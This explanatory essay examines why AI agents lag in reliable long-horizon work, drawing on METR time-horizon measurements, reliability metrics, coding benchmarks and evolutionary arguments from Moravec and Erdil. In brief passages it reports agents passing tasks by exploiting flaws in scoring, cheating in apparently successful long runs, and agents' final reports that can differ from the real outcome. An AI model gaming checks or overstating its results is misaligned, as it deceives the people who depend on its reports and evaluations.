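# Why AI agents that act reliably over long horizons lag behind language and coding skills

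## What is the puzzle about AI agents and long tasks?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by repeatedly taking an action, seeing the result, and choosing the next action. Most current agents run on large language models, which produce text, including computer code, by predicting what comes next. These models wrote fluently and were good at short programming tasks well before agents could reliably finish long pieces of work. The gap has narrowed considerably since 2025 but remains. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

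In April 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked in *Questions about the Future of AI*, "Why don't we have reliable agents yet?" Patel thought agency might be a thin layer over what a model already knows, like the search procedure that game-playing programs use to try lines of moves and back out of bad ones. Or agency might be much harder to develop than that. Elsewhere in the essay, Patel wondered whether training for reasoning does little more than make a model more likely to write a few useful words, such as "wait" or "let's backtrack".

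### Two answers

The argument that acting reliably over long horizons is harder draws on evolution. It extends Moravec's paradox, the observation that adult reasoning tasks are easier for machines than the perception and movement of a small child. Animals evolved over hundreds of millions of years into coherent goal-seekers that can cope while their surroundings change, whereas human language and abstract reasoning evolved over at most hundreds of thousands of years. Engineers might therefore need much longer to reproduce the older skill. Patel's example was that AI reached expert-level mathematics before any AI could pick up, without practice, a video game made for ten-year-olds.

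The rebuttal, which Patel placed directly below, is that capabilities arrive in the order in which relevant training data become available, regardless of how long ago the skills evolved. On this view, language and coding came first because developers had text from the internet and code shared on GitHub. Locomotion has been evolving for more than a quarter of a billion years, yet robots from the Chinese firm Unitree walk very well. The data explanation is that a simulator makes walking practice easy to get.

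If the evolutionary explanation is right, goal-directed action should stay difficult across many fields and improve slowly. If the data explanation is right, the lag should shrink wherever someone collects or creates the missing practice data. The data explanation removes one reason to think agency is hard, but it doesn't imply that agency is a small addition to existing skills. Records of long, purposeful work could still be scarce and expensive to make, in which case agents would lag for just as long.

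### What an agent does, step by step

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a program that lets a user log in when the password field is empty. Suppose the job is to fix the program and release the corrected version to its users.

A language model on its own can do part of this. If someone pastes in the faulty login function, the model writes a better one, but it doesn't open the other files, run anything, or check whether the new function works.

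To make an agent, developers put the model inside a harness, which is ordinary software that carries out the actions the model requests and feeds the results back to it. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines such an agent as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any action the model can request, such as reading a file or running a command. The goal determines when the loop should stop. Earlier steps stay in the conversation and serve as short-term memory.

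In the login case, the agent lists the files, reads the login code, edits it and runs the tests through the harness. One test fails unexpectedly because a nightly backup script has been logging in with an empty password. The agent can give the script a password, write an exception for it, or redesign how scripts log in. Whichever it picks, it still has to correct the documentation, write notes for users, raise the version number, build the package and publish it.

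A trajectory is the full record of one such attempt, including its observations, actions and outcome. Anthropic distinguishes the outcome from what the agent reports at the end. For example, an agent may report that the new version is out, but the outcome is whether users can download it.

This is a long-horizon task because its steps depend on one another. Correcting sixty unrelated spelling mistakes also takes many steps, but a slip in one doesn't affect the rest. Here, if the agent writes an exception for the backup script early on, it has to account for that exception in the documentation much later, and the exception may leave open the hole the agent was supposed to close. According to *StateHarness* (2026), a local change in a software project can affect tests, documentation and dependent code many steps later. An agent with no lasting picture of the project may keep rebuilding its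 understanding from the raw code and lose track of decisions and unfinished work.

The model's abilities come largely from two stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict a very large body of existing text, which teaches it what login code and release notes usually look like. Patel compared the result to a human skimming every textbook ever written. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards whatever earned reward. For the login fault, the reward could depend on tests that check whether the program now rejects an empty password.

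In early 2025 this second stage was still small. Patel cited a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI companies were spending only about $1 million on RL, and contrasted this with the hundreds of millions spent on the underlying model. Patel also pointed out that training takes more resources as tasks get longer, because a model may have to do two hours of computer work before anyone can see whether the result is right.

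### Once, nearly every time, and for a long time

A reader who replied to Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site asked what agency is, and suspected that the word covers several different abilities: making plans and tracking them, staying focused on what matters, and knowing when to try another approach. Claims about what agents can do are similarly ambiguous. "This agent can release software" might mean that it has done so once, that it does so nearly every time, or that it can keep working on a release that would take a person a week.

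An agent shows capability by completing a task once. Testers often measure this with pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed. A stricter score, pass^k, counts the task as solved only if all k attempts succeed. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts. Its chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, but its chance of succeeding all three times is 0.75³, or about 42%.

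That calculation applies the same chance of success to every task. But an agent that always repairs three kinds of fault and never repairs a fourth can also average 75%. Such an agent is much easier to use, because its owner can avoid giving it the fourth kind. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. It uses "reliability" only for repeated success, and treats the average success rate as capability.

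Both patterns appear in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis with three attempts per task. On one group of tasks, whenever OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved a task at least once, it solved it all three times. On another group, 11 of 13 agents solved no task on all three attempts, and the failures recurred from attempt to attempt. More attempts would do little for an agent that fails this way because it lacks a capability, whereas an agent that succeeds on some attempts and fails on others already has the capability.

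In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton tested whether reliability improves automatically as models get more capable. They tested 15 models, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks): 165 assistant tasks, such as web research, from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They also reworded the instructions, injected faults into the tools, and asked the agents how confident they were.

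Accuracy rose a lot over two years, but overall reliability by this measure rose only a little, with moderate gains on customer service and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model varies more between runs because it has more ways of going about a task. They acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and they tried only one harness on each. Their measure also gives credit for failing predictably, so scores could stay flat even if agents succeed far more often than they used to. Still, an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant because a person checks its work, but it would be unacceptable if left alone with the login system.

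Duration is separate from both. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testing organisation METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. The agent's own running time is a poor guide, since an agent can run for hours without making progress. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, such as 50% or 80%. The time horizon combines duration with reliability, so an agent's horizon is shorter at 80% than at 50%. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were also reporting, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities had become harder to measure.

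Length is only part of what makes a task hard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents working unaided finished the company's own research tasks 46% of the time when the work would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of the time when it would take four to eight. The kind of work made a larger difference. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

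### Coding is both a short task and a long one

Patel's contrast puts coding among the things AI learned early, which is true of some coding. Researchers' coding tests have become more demanding, as *ProjDevBench* (2026) and *ICAE-Bench* (2026) both describe. HumanEval, an early benchmark, requires writing one self-contained function. SWE-bench requires fixing a reported problem in an existing project, and newer tests require building a whole project from a description. *ProjDevBench* argues that good results on the simpler tests do not establish competence at building whole projects. The reason *ICAE-Bench* gives is that most of the older tests assume the software already exists and needs only completing, editing or repair.

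Rewriting the login function belongs to the lowest level, and fixing the fault belongs to the middle one. Models improved quickly at the middle level. Anthropic reports that their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year.

Agents are less reliable when they have to build a whole release. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 115 real version upgrades from 17 open-source projects, gave agents the older version, and asked them to build what the newer one had introduced. The median upgrade changed about 3,700 lines of code across 51 files, compared with roughly 33 lines for a typical SWE-bench Verified fix. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, completing 39.1% of the upgrades in full and averaging 69% with credit for partial work. Agents typically finished several parts of an upgrade and then stalled where the parts had to fit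 together. Stronger models have come out since that test in May 2026, so the 39.1% is dated.

A later comparison put the same agents on short and long tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, ran three commercial coding agents in configurations they had chosen in July 2026. Without helpers, the agents fully solved these shares of the tasks:

| Task | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
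|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one reported problem (SWE-bench Verified) | 71% | 83% | 77% |
| Rebuild a software component in another programming language (RepoZero) | 40% | 43% | 37% |
| Build a project from a written specification (NL2Repo) | 35% | 58% | 58% |
| Rebuild a whole program from a working copy and its manual (ProgramBench) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each ProgramBench run had a limit of 40 minutes. Claude Code and Kimi Code used nearly all of it on average, so the time limit explains a good part of why none of their programs passed every test. It explains less for Codex, which stopped after 23 minutes on average. Codex's programs passed 54% of the tests, but none passed all of them.

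In one run that allowed sub-agents, Kimi Code had to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. At 17.5 minutes it divided 22 of the program's commands among 20 sub-agents, then waited for all of them to report back, assuming they could take up to two hours. Time ran out while it was still waiting. Several commands were missing, the combined program had never been tested, and the result passed 92 of 440 tests. The agent could write individual commands, but a decision it made before the run was half over about how to organise the work left no time to combine them.

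So the lag exists even within programming, which makes both of Patel's answers harder to state. Writing a function and shipping a release are equally recent in evolutionary terms. A defender of the evolutionary explanation has to hold that shipping a release draws on an ancient capacity for pursuing goals and that writing a function mostly doesn't. GitHub contains finished projects as well as finished functions, so a defender of the data explanation has to identify what is missing from GitHub.

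## How far do agents lag today?

In 2019, the best models could complete tasks in METR's agent tests that take a person two seconds, and in 2026 they could complete tasks that take a person more than a full working day. Inside OpenAI, agents working alone still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The two results come from different kinds of tasks and different ways of estimating how long people need. The apparent size of the remaining lag depends on which result one uses and how often an agent has to succeed.

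### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks of very different lengths. In January 2026 it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives some examples. The shortest tasks, such as answering a question about a programming language's syntax, take seconds. Speeding up a program that simulates trades, without losing any of its functions, takes a programmer about eight hours. One of the longest, at about 30 hours, is fixing a four-wheeled robot's steering software so that the robot follows a curved path quickly even when its wheels slip. Every task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

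METR then times professionals doing the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, and METR pays them to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

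METR then runs a model in a harness six times on each task, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Some runs pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so human reviewers check suspicious runs and correct their scores.

The last step turns success rates into a length. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. In other words, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with a high chance of success on short tasks and a low one on long tasks. One way to write the curve is

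p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^β has to equal ¼, so the 80% time horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5, when success falls more gradually with length.

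METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

On the tasks they complete, agents are usually several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an average success rate of about 50% on tasks that take people two hours, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the earlier set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

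METR also uses only tasks whose steps depend on one another, so it counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks rather than a single thousand-hour task.

### From two seconds to more than a working day

The figures below for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 revision, and the others come from Lee. The last column shows METR's confidence intervals.

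| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

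From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Growth has been faster among recent models, but the estimate depends on the tasks used. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on METR's old task set and 131 days on the new one, even though the two sets overlap heavily. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days on the new set.

METR's 2026 estimates have wide intervals because it has too few hard tasks. To put an upper limit on an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours, the figure Becker remembered, to eight or 20 hours.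 When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also expects many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part.

METR's update of 20 November 2026 added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), exponential growth continued for some capabilities, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

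Nine days later, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tested how much METR's earlier results depend on its human timings. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, although it may rest on a few people's times or on an estimate. When ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty throughout the calculation, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28% to 47%, and if the human timings were all too high or too low by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The speed of progress is therefore better established than the level agents have reached. However, METR may have timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler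 lacked the data to test this.

Other evidence suggests that agents can now finish very long programming projects. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers tests of the strongest internal models at four AI companies. Where progress is easy to check, as in rebuilding existing software or finding security holes, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. On the MirrorCode benchmark, agents recreated some complex programs in another programming language without seeing the original code, work that would take a person weeks. Li and colleagues' comparison had a 40-minute limit, so the failure of its three commercial agents to rebuild any whole program is weak evidence of what agents can do with more time. But METR also found that agents had cheated in several of the apparently successful runs on its long tasks.

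### Succeeding four times in five

The headline time horizons are the task lengths at which agents succeed 50% of the time. When Claude Mythos Preview reached a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, some commentators said it had broken METR's graph. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI progress, responded to alarm over the model in May 2026 with *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He objected that a graph with such a low bar does not address reliability at all, and pointed out that the same tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success.

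*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the method, reported an 80% horizon about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. The gap looked much larger in February 2026, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%, a factor of almost 14. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March, and by April the 50% figure was about 12 hours.

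Part of that gap comes from the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fit depends heavily on how models perform on very easy tasks. A few failures on those tasks make the curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to the February figures for Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would be about 9.4 hours, 4.5 times its 80% horizon of about 2.1 hours.

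The later figures for Mythos Preview fit this. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam gives its 80% horizon as four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. So on METR's tasks, requiring an agent to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% cuts the length of the tasks it can take on to about a quarter. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon lags the 50% horizon by about seven months. METR found very similar trends for the two and expects the same at higher success rates.

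The gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently also appears on single questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, developed from ones that some model had already answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question.

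Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Since none of the questions in their exam is a long task, some of agents' inconsistency must have little to do with task length. However, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam mostly measures how well models see and is only weak evidence about agents that work entirely with code.

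### Success rates on real work

OpenAI's internal estimates cover tasks that its researchers actually wanted done. From March to October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate on the longer tasks was a little more than half the rate on the shorter ones in March, and about three quarters of it by October.

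OpenAI gives a success rate of 35% for launching training runs, besides the 79% for monitoring them and the 25% for the code that runs finished models. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives rates of 72% for technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents at OpenAI do worse at some kinds of programming, a skill they are supposed to have learned early, than at analysis or communication.

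These rates depend on what the staff choose to delegate, and OpenAI warns that this choice may have changed as the models improved. Success rates would rise without any change in the model if researchers learned which jobs suit an agent and stopped delegating the others, but the figures would understate the improvement if researchers gave better agents harder jobs. The choice of jobs could also skew the comparison between kinds of work, because researchers may give agents routine monitoring but only the most awkward problems in the serving code.

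Researchers value the agents highly despite the failures. When OpenAI asked how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. The median answer to a separate question about giving up staff was 40% of the team. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives a broader comparison by testing agents on real paid freelance projects and measuring how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

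That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, which is strong evidence that progress extends beyond tests designed for software. But Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional standard on nearly six in ten projects, and the other two models fell short on nearly eight in ten.

### Do benchmark horizons overstate real ones?

Naam argues that the popular charts of time horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. People often estimate the horizon of a model that METR hasn't tested from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubled with every five points on the index. Naam compares such estimates with data from inside AI companies, where agents handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. The estimates from the index are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours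 for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

Naam had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. Naam also claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart would imply. Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out messy work.

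OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Take three hours and six hours as the middle of its two bands, and fit METR's kind of curve to the success rates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at about 3 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at about 6 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The October result is close to Naam's 16 minutes. The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon hardly changed, which supports Naam's claim about slow growth and conflicts with METR's expectation that the two rise together. But two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures are extrapolated from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Impossible tasks would also lower the 80% horizon a lot. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to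 succeed at nearly 90% of the others to reach 80% overall.

The comparison also mixes two ways of measuring a task's length. METR says its times are probably too long for an expert, because the people it pays start each task with little or no background. A two-hour task on its scale takes a new employee or freelance contractor two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time. Naam cites an estimate that the difference could be as much as tenfold, which would shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold. OpenAI's tasks come from researchers who know their own systems, so this correction could account for most of the discrepancy, though nobody has measured it for these tasks.

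The cleanliness of test tasks could explain some of the rest. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real, economically valuable work, which tends to involve other people and has results that no program can score. When its researchers judged agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, performance dropped substantially. For example, according to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' fixes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified.

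In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. Witkin says the sample of people METR timed is too small and too biased, and quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. According to that list, none of METR's tasks involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

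These criticisms make the horizon a weaker measure of how much work someone can hand to an agent, but they don't show that the upward trend is an artefact of the tests. Over the same period, OpenAI's internal success rates at least doubled, and scores on freelance projects rose even faster. Naam is right about the level of the horizon, at least for work that has to succeed four times in five. Witkin's stronger conclusion is hard to reconcile with the gains on real work.

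### What lag remains in late 2026

Agents have largely caught up on programming tasks that have a clear specification and an automatic check, if a 50% success rate is enough. On these tasks, the best agents can complete work that would take an expert days, and sometimes weeks. In early 2025, the limit was about an hour.

Agents still lag in reliability. On METR's tasks, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the length of task an agent can handle to about a quarter. On research work inside OpenAI, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is a little over two hours, and for 80% success it is about 15 minutes. The best agent matches a professional on about two in five freelance projects. A current language model can write a clear page or a correct short function almost every time, but none of these measurements shows an agent completing a day of ordinary professional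 work that reliably.

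## Is agency hard to build because evolution spent so long on it?

Moravec's paradox is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold a billion years of experience about the world and how to survive in it. Abstract thought, which Moravec called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", may be less than 100,000 years old, and it works only because this older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. On this view, people find reasoning hard because they have not yet mastered it, not because it is especially hard in itself. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*,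 a critical essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, reproduces both passages.

The observation came from robotics laboratories. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that programs that only reasoned did their jobs about as well as college freshmen. When researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but the best machine robotics could offer for moving the pieces was unreliable. Moravec estimated that the average computer of the day was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving. People had failed to appreciate the skill involved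 in perceiving and moving because all humans and most animals have it.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had learned the same lesson at MIT in the late 1960s. With Seymour Papert and their students, he built a robot that stacked children's blocks using a mechanical hand and a television camera. *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (Minsky, 1986), describes the many small programs this took. Some planned what to do, and others checked at every step that the plan had worked. Even a rule such as "don't take a block out of the tower to build the tower" was complicated, because following it requires keeping track of which objects already serve an earlier goal. Minsky concluded, "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best."

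Minsky's list of hidden skills included planning and anticipating, but Moravec's paradox covered perception and movement, not pursuing a goal for days. *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) even treated planning as the part that already worked, and praised STRIPS, a planning program for a robot called Shakey. To push a block off a platform, Shakey found a ramp, pushed it against the platform and drove up it, and STRIPS could revise the plan if something went wrong. Shakey's vision was much worse, taking about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene.

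One example in the 1984 essay resembles the troubles of a modern agent. Moravec imagined sending a robot named Uranus to fetch a cup from the third room along a corridor. Uranus misses the second door because of posters and bad lighting, so it counts the fourth door as the third and heads into a stairwell. A separate program that detects drops takes over and backs the robot away. Moravec compared this to an octopus, whose nervous system evolved independently of ours, breaking off a hunt at a hint of danger. So Moravec thought that moving animals had evolved ways of coping with surprises, but the surprises he described are dealt with in seconds or minutes.

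### Erdil's stronger version

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought Moravec had noticed something important but that age alone couldn't explain it. Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, offered a more detailed argument, which Erdil called speculative. It runs roughly as follows:

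1. The genome is far too small to store the strengths of the brain's connections.
2. Evolution therefore tuned the brain's layout, its learning algorithm and some basic instincts, and each person's experience sets the connections.
3. Natural selection is slow, so the skills it tuned most are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction.
4. Heavy tuning leaves little variation, so small differences between people suggest a heavily tuned skill.
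5. For those skills the brain has much better algorithms than engineers do, so AI will match people at them later, unless it can make up the difference with much more training data.

The third premise is about communication. An individual gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly, so the skill can be old without selection having tuned it much. Erdil illustrates how slow selection is with antibiotic resistance, which is extremely valuable to bacteria but can take hundreds of generations to become predominant even in a laboratory.

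This premise also assumes that evolution had a lot left to improve. If it found the best possible design early, the extra hundreds of millions of years added nothing. Erdil acknowledges this and treats AI's poor performance on some evolutionarily old skills as evidence, though not decisive evidence, that better designs exist. That is a little circular, since the argument is meant to explain that poor performance.

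The last premise also gives training data a role. Erdil expected AI to take over software engineering relatively early both because it is new in evolutionary terms and because GitHub holds so much code. The evolutionary and data explanations therefore predict the same thing for coding, but different things for old skills with plentiful data, such as walking, which robots can practise in simulators.

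### Checking the numbers

The first two premises rest on a comparison of sizes. These are Erdil's inputs, with the arithmetic for the genome corrected:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the genome | 3 billion base pairs × 2 bits | 750 MB |
| Information in the brain's connections | 100 trillion synapses × 8 bits | 100 TB |
| Brain's processing speed | 100 trillion synapses × 1 to 100 firings a second | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second |
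| Processing before about age 30 | Speed × 1 billion seconds | 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations |

The human genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each pair takes two bits because DNA has four possible bases, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 MB. Erdil gives about 400 MB, which is close to what one bit per pair would give.

The correction doesn't change the conclusion. The synapses, the connections between nerve cells, would need about 130,000 times as much storage as the genome has, instead of 250,000 times. Even if each synapse stored only one bit, the brain would hold 12.5 TB, nearly 17,000 times as much as the genome. Humans also share a significant portion of their genome with plants, which have no nervous system.

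The first premise is solid, but the second claims more than the numbers support. A genome can't list 100 trillion arbitrary connection strengths, but it can specify a large regular structure with a short rule, for instance by repeating one circuit millions of times. It could also hold a modest amount of knowledge. An artificial neural network with 750 million parameters, at eight bits each, would take up 750 MB, about the size of the human genome. Moravec's examples of inborn knowledge included sensing when a height is dangerous or whether an animal is a threat. The arithmetic doesn't rule these out, though it does rule out evolution having specified most of the detail in an adult brain.

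The lifetime figure is also reasonable, since a billion seconds is just under 32 years. Erdil argued that by 2024 the leading AI systems had matched or passed the brain in computing power and had seen far more data. If performance depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and people still do some things better, the brain must have better algorithms for those things. Moravec's 1991 estimate of the brain's speed would strengthen this argument, because at ten trillion operations a second it is ten to a thousand times lower than Erdil's range.

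None of this identifies which skills have the better algorithms. For that Erdil relies on the fourth premise.

### Do small differences between people reveal a tuned skill?

Erdil argues that genes might easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another, but nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as somebody else's, because selection has worked on metabolism for so long that the bad versions are gone. People judge how difficult a skill is by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so they mistake the skills evolution has tuned for easy ones.

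Erdil and Barnett, who were colleagues at Epoch AI, discussed chess as an example in a 2025 podcast. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts their results. A medium-strength club player might have a rating of 1200 and a world champion 2800. With a gap of d points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

so a gap of 1600 points gives the club player about one point in 10,000 games. For computers, crossing the same gap took roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined. Human brains don't differ nearly that much in size or energy use. Erdil concluded that evolution had hardly optimised people for chess at all, which would explain why random differences between people matter so much. Barnett's contrasting case was handling objects. Almost anyone can use a fork or put together flat-pack furniture,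 and the best people at it aren't dramatically better.

Erdil's essay itself mentions a problem with this example. The test is supposed to compare people with the same amount of training, but a world champion has usually practised for many thousands of hours more than a club player, so some of those 1600 points come from practice.

Readers of the essay also questioned whether movement varies so little between people. One pointed to Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players, whom hardly anyone could match with any amount of training. Another answered that walking and running are the fairer comparison, since evolution worked on those. The fastest marathon takes about two hours and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, a ratio of 4.5, whereas an ordinary person wouldn't beat the best chess players even with 4.5 times as long to think. But the marathon ratio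 compares hours while the chess ratio compares computing power, and nobody has worked out how much more computing power a robot would need to run 4.5 times as fast.

Small differences between people in a skill can also come from everyone practising it. People walk every day from infancy. In countries with universal schooling, most adults read fluently, even though writing is only about 5,000 years old. Erdil calls the variance test one signal among many, which seems about right.

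### From movement to agency

In the same podcast, Erdil said that the abilities that matter most in the economy are agency, executive function and adapting plans to changing circumstances, and that AI was improving at them far more slowly than at mathematics. Barnett observed that people overlook these abilities because nearly everyone has them. Erdil replied that this is also why they are likely to be harder, since evolution has probably optimised them more. By the numbered premises, evolution should have heavily tuned the ability to pursue a goal in changing surroundings, because it is valuable, nearly universal and ancient.

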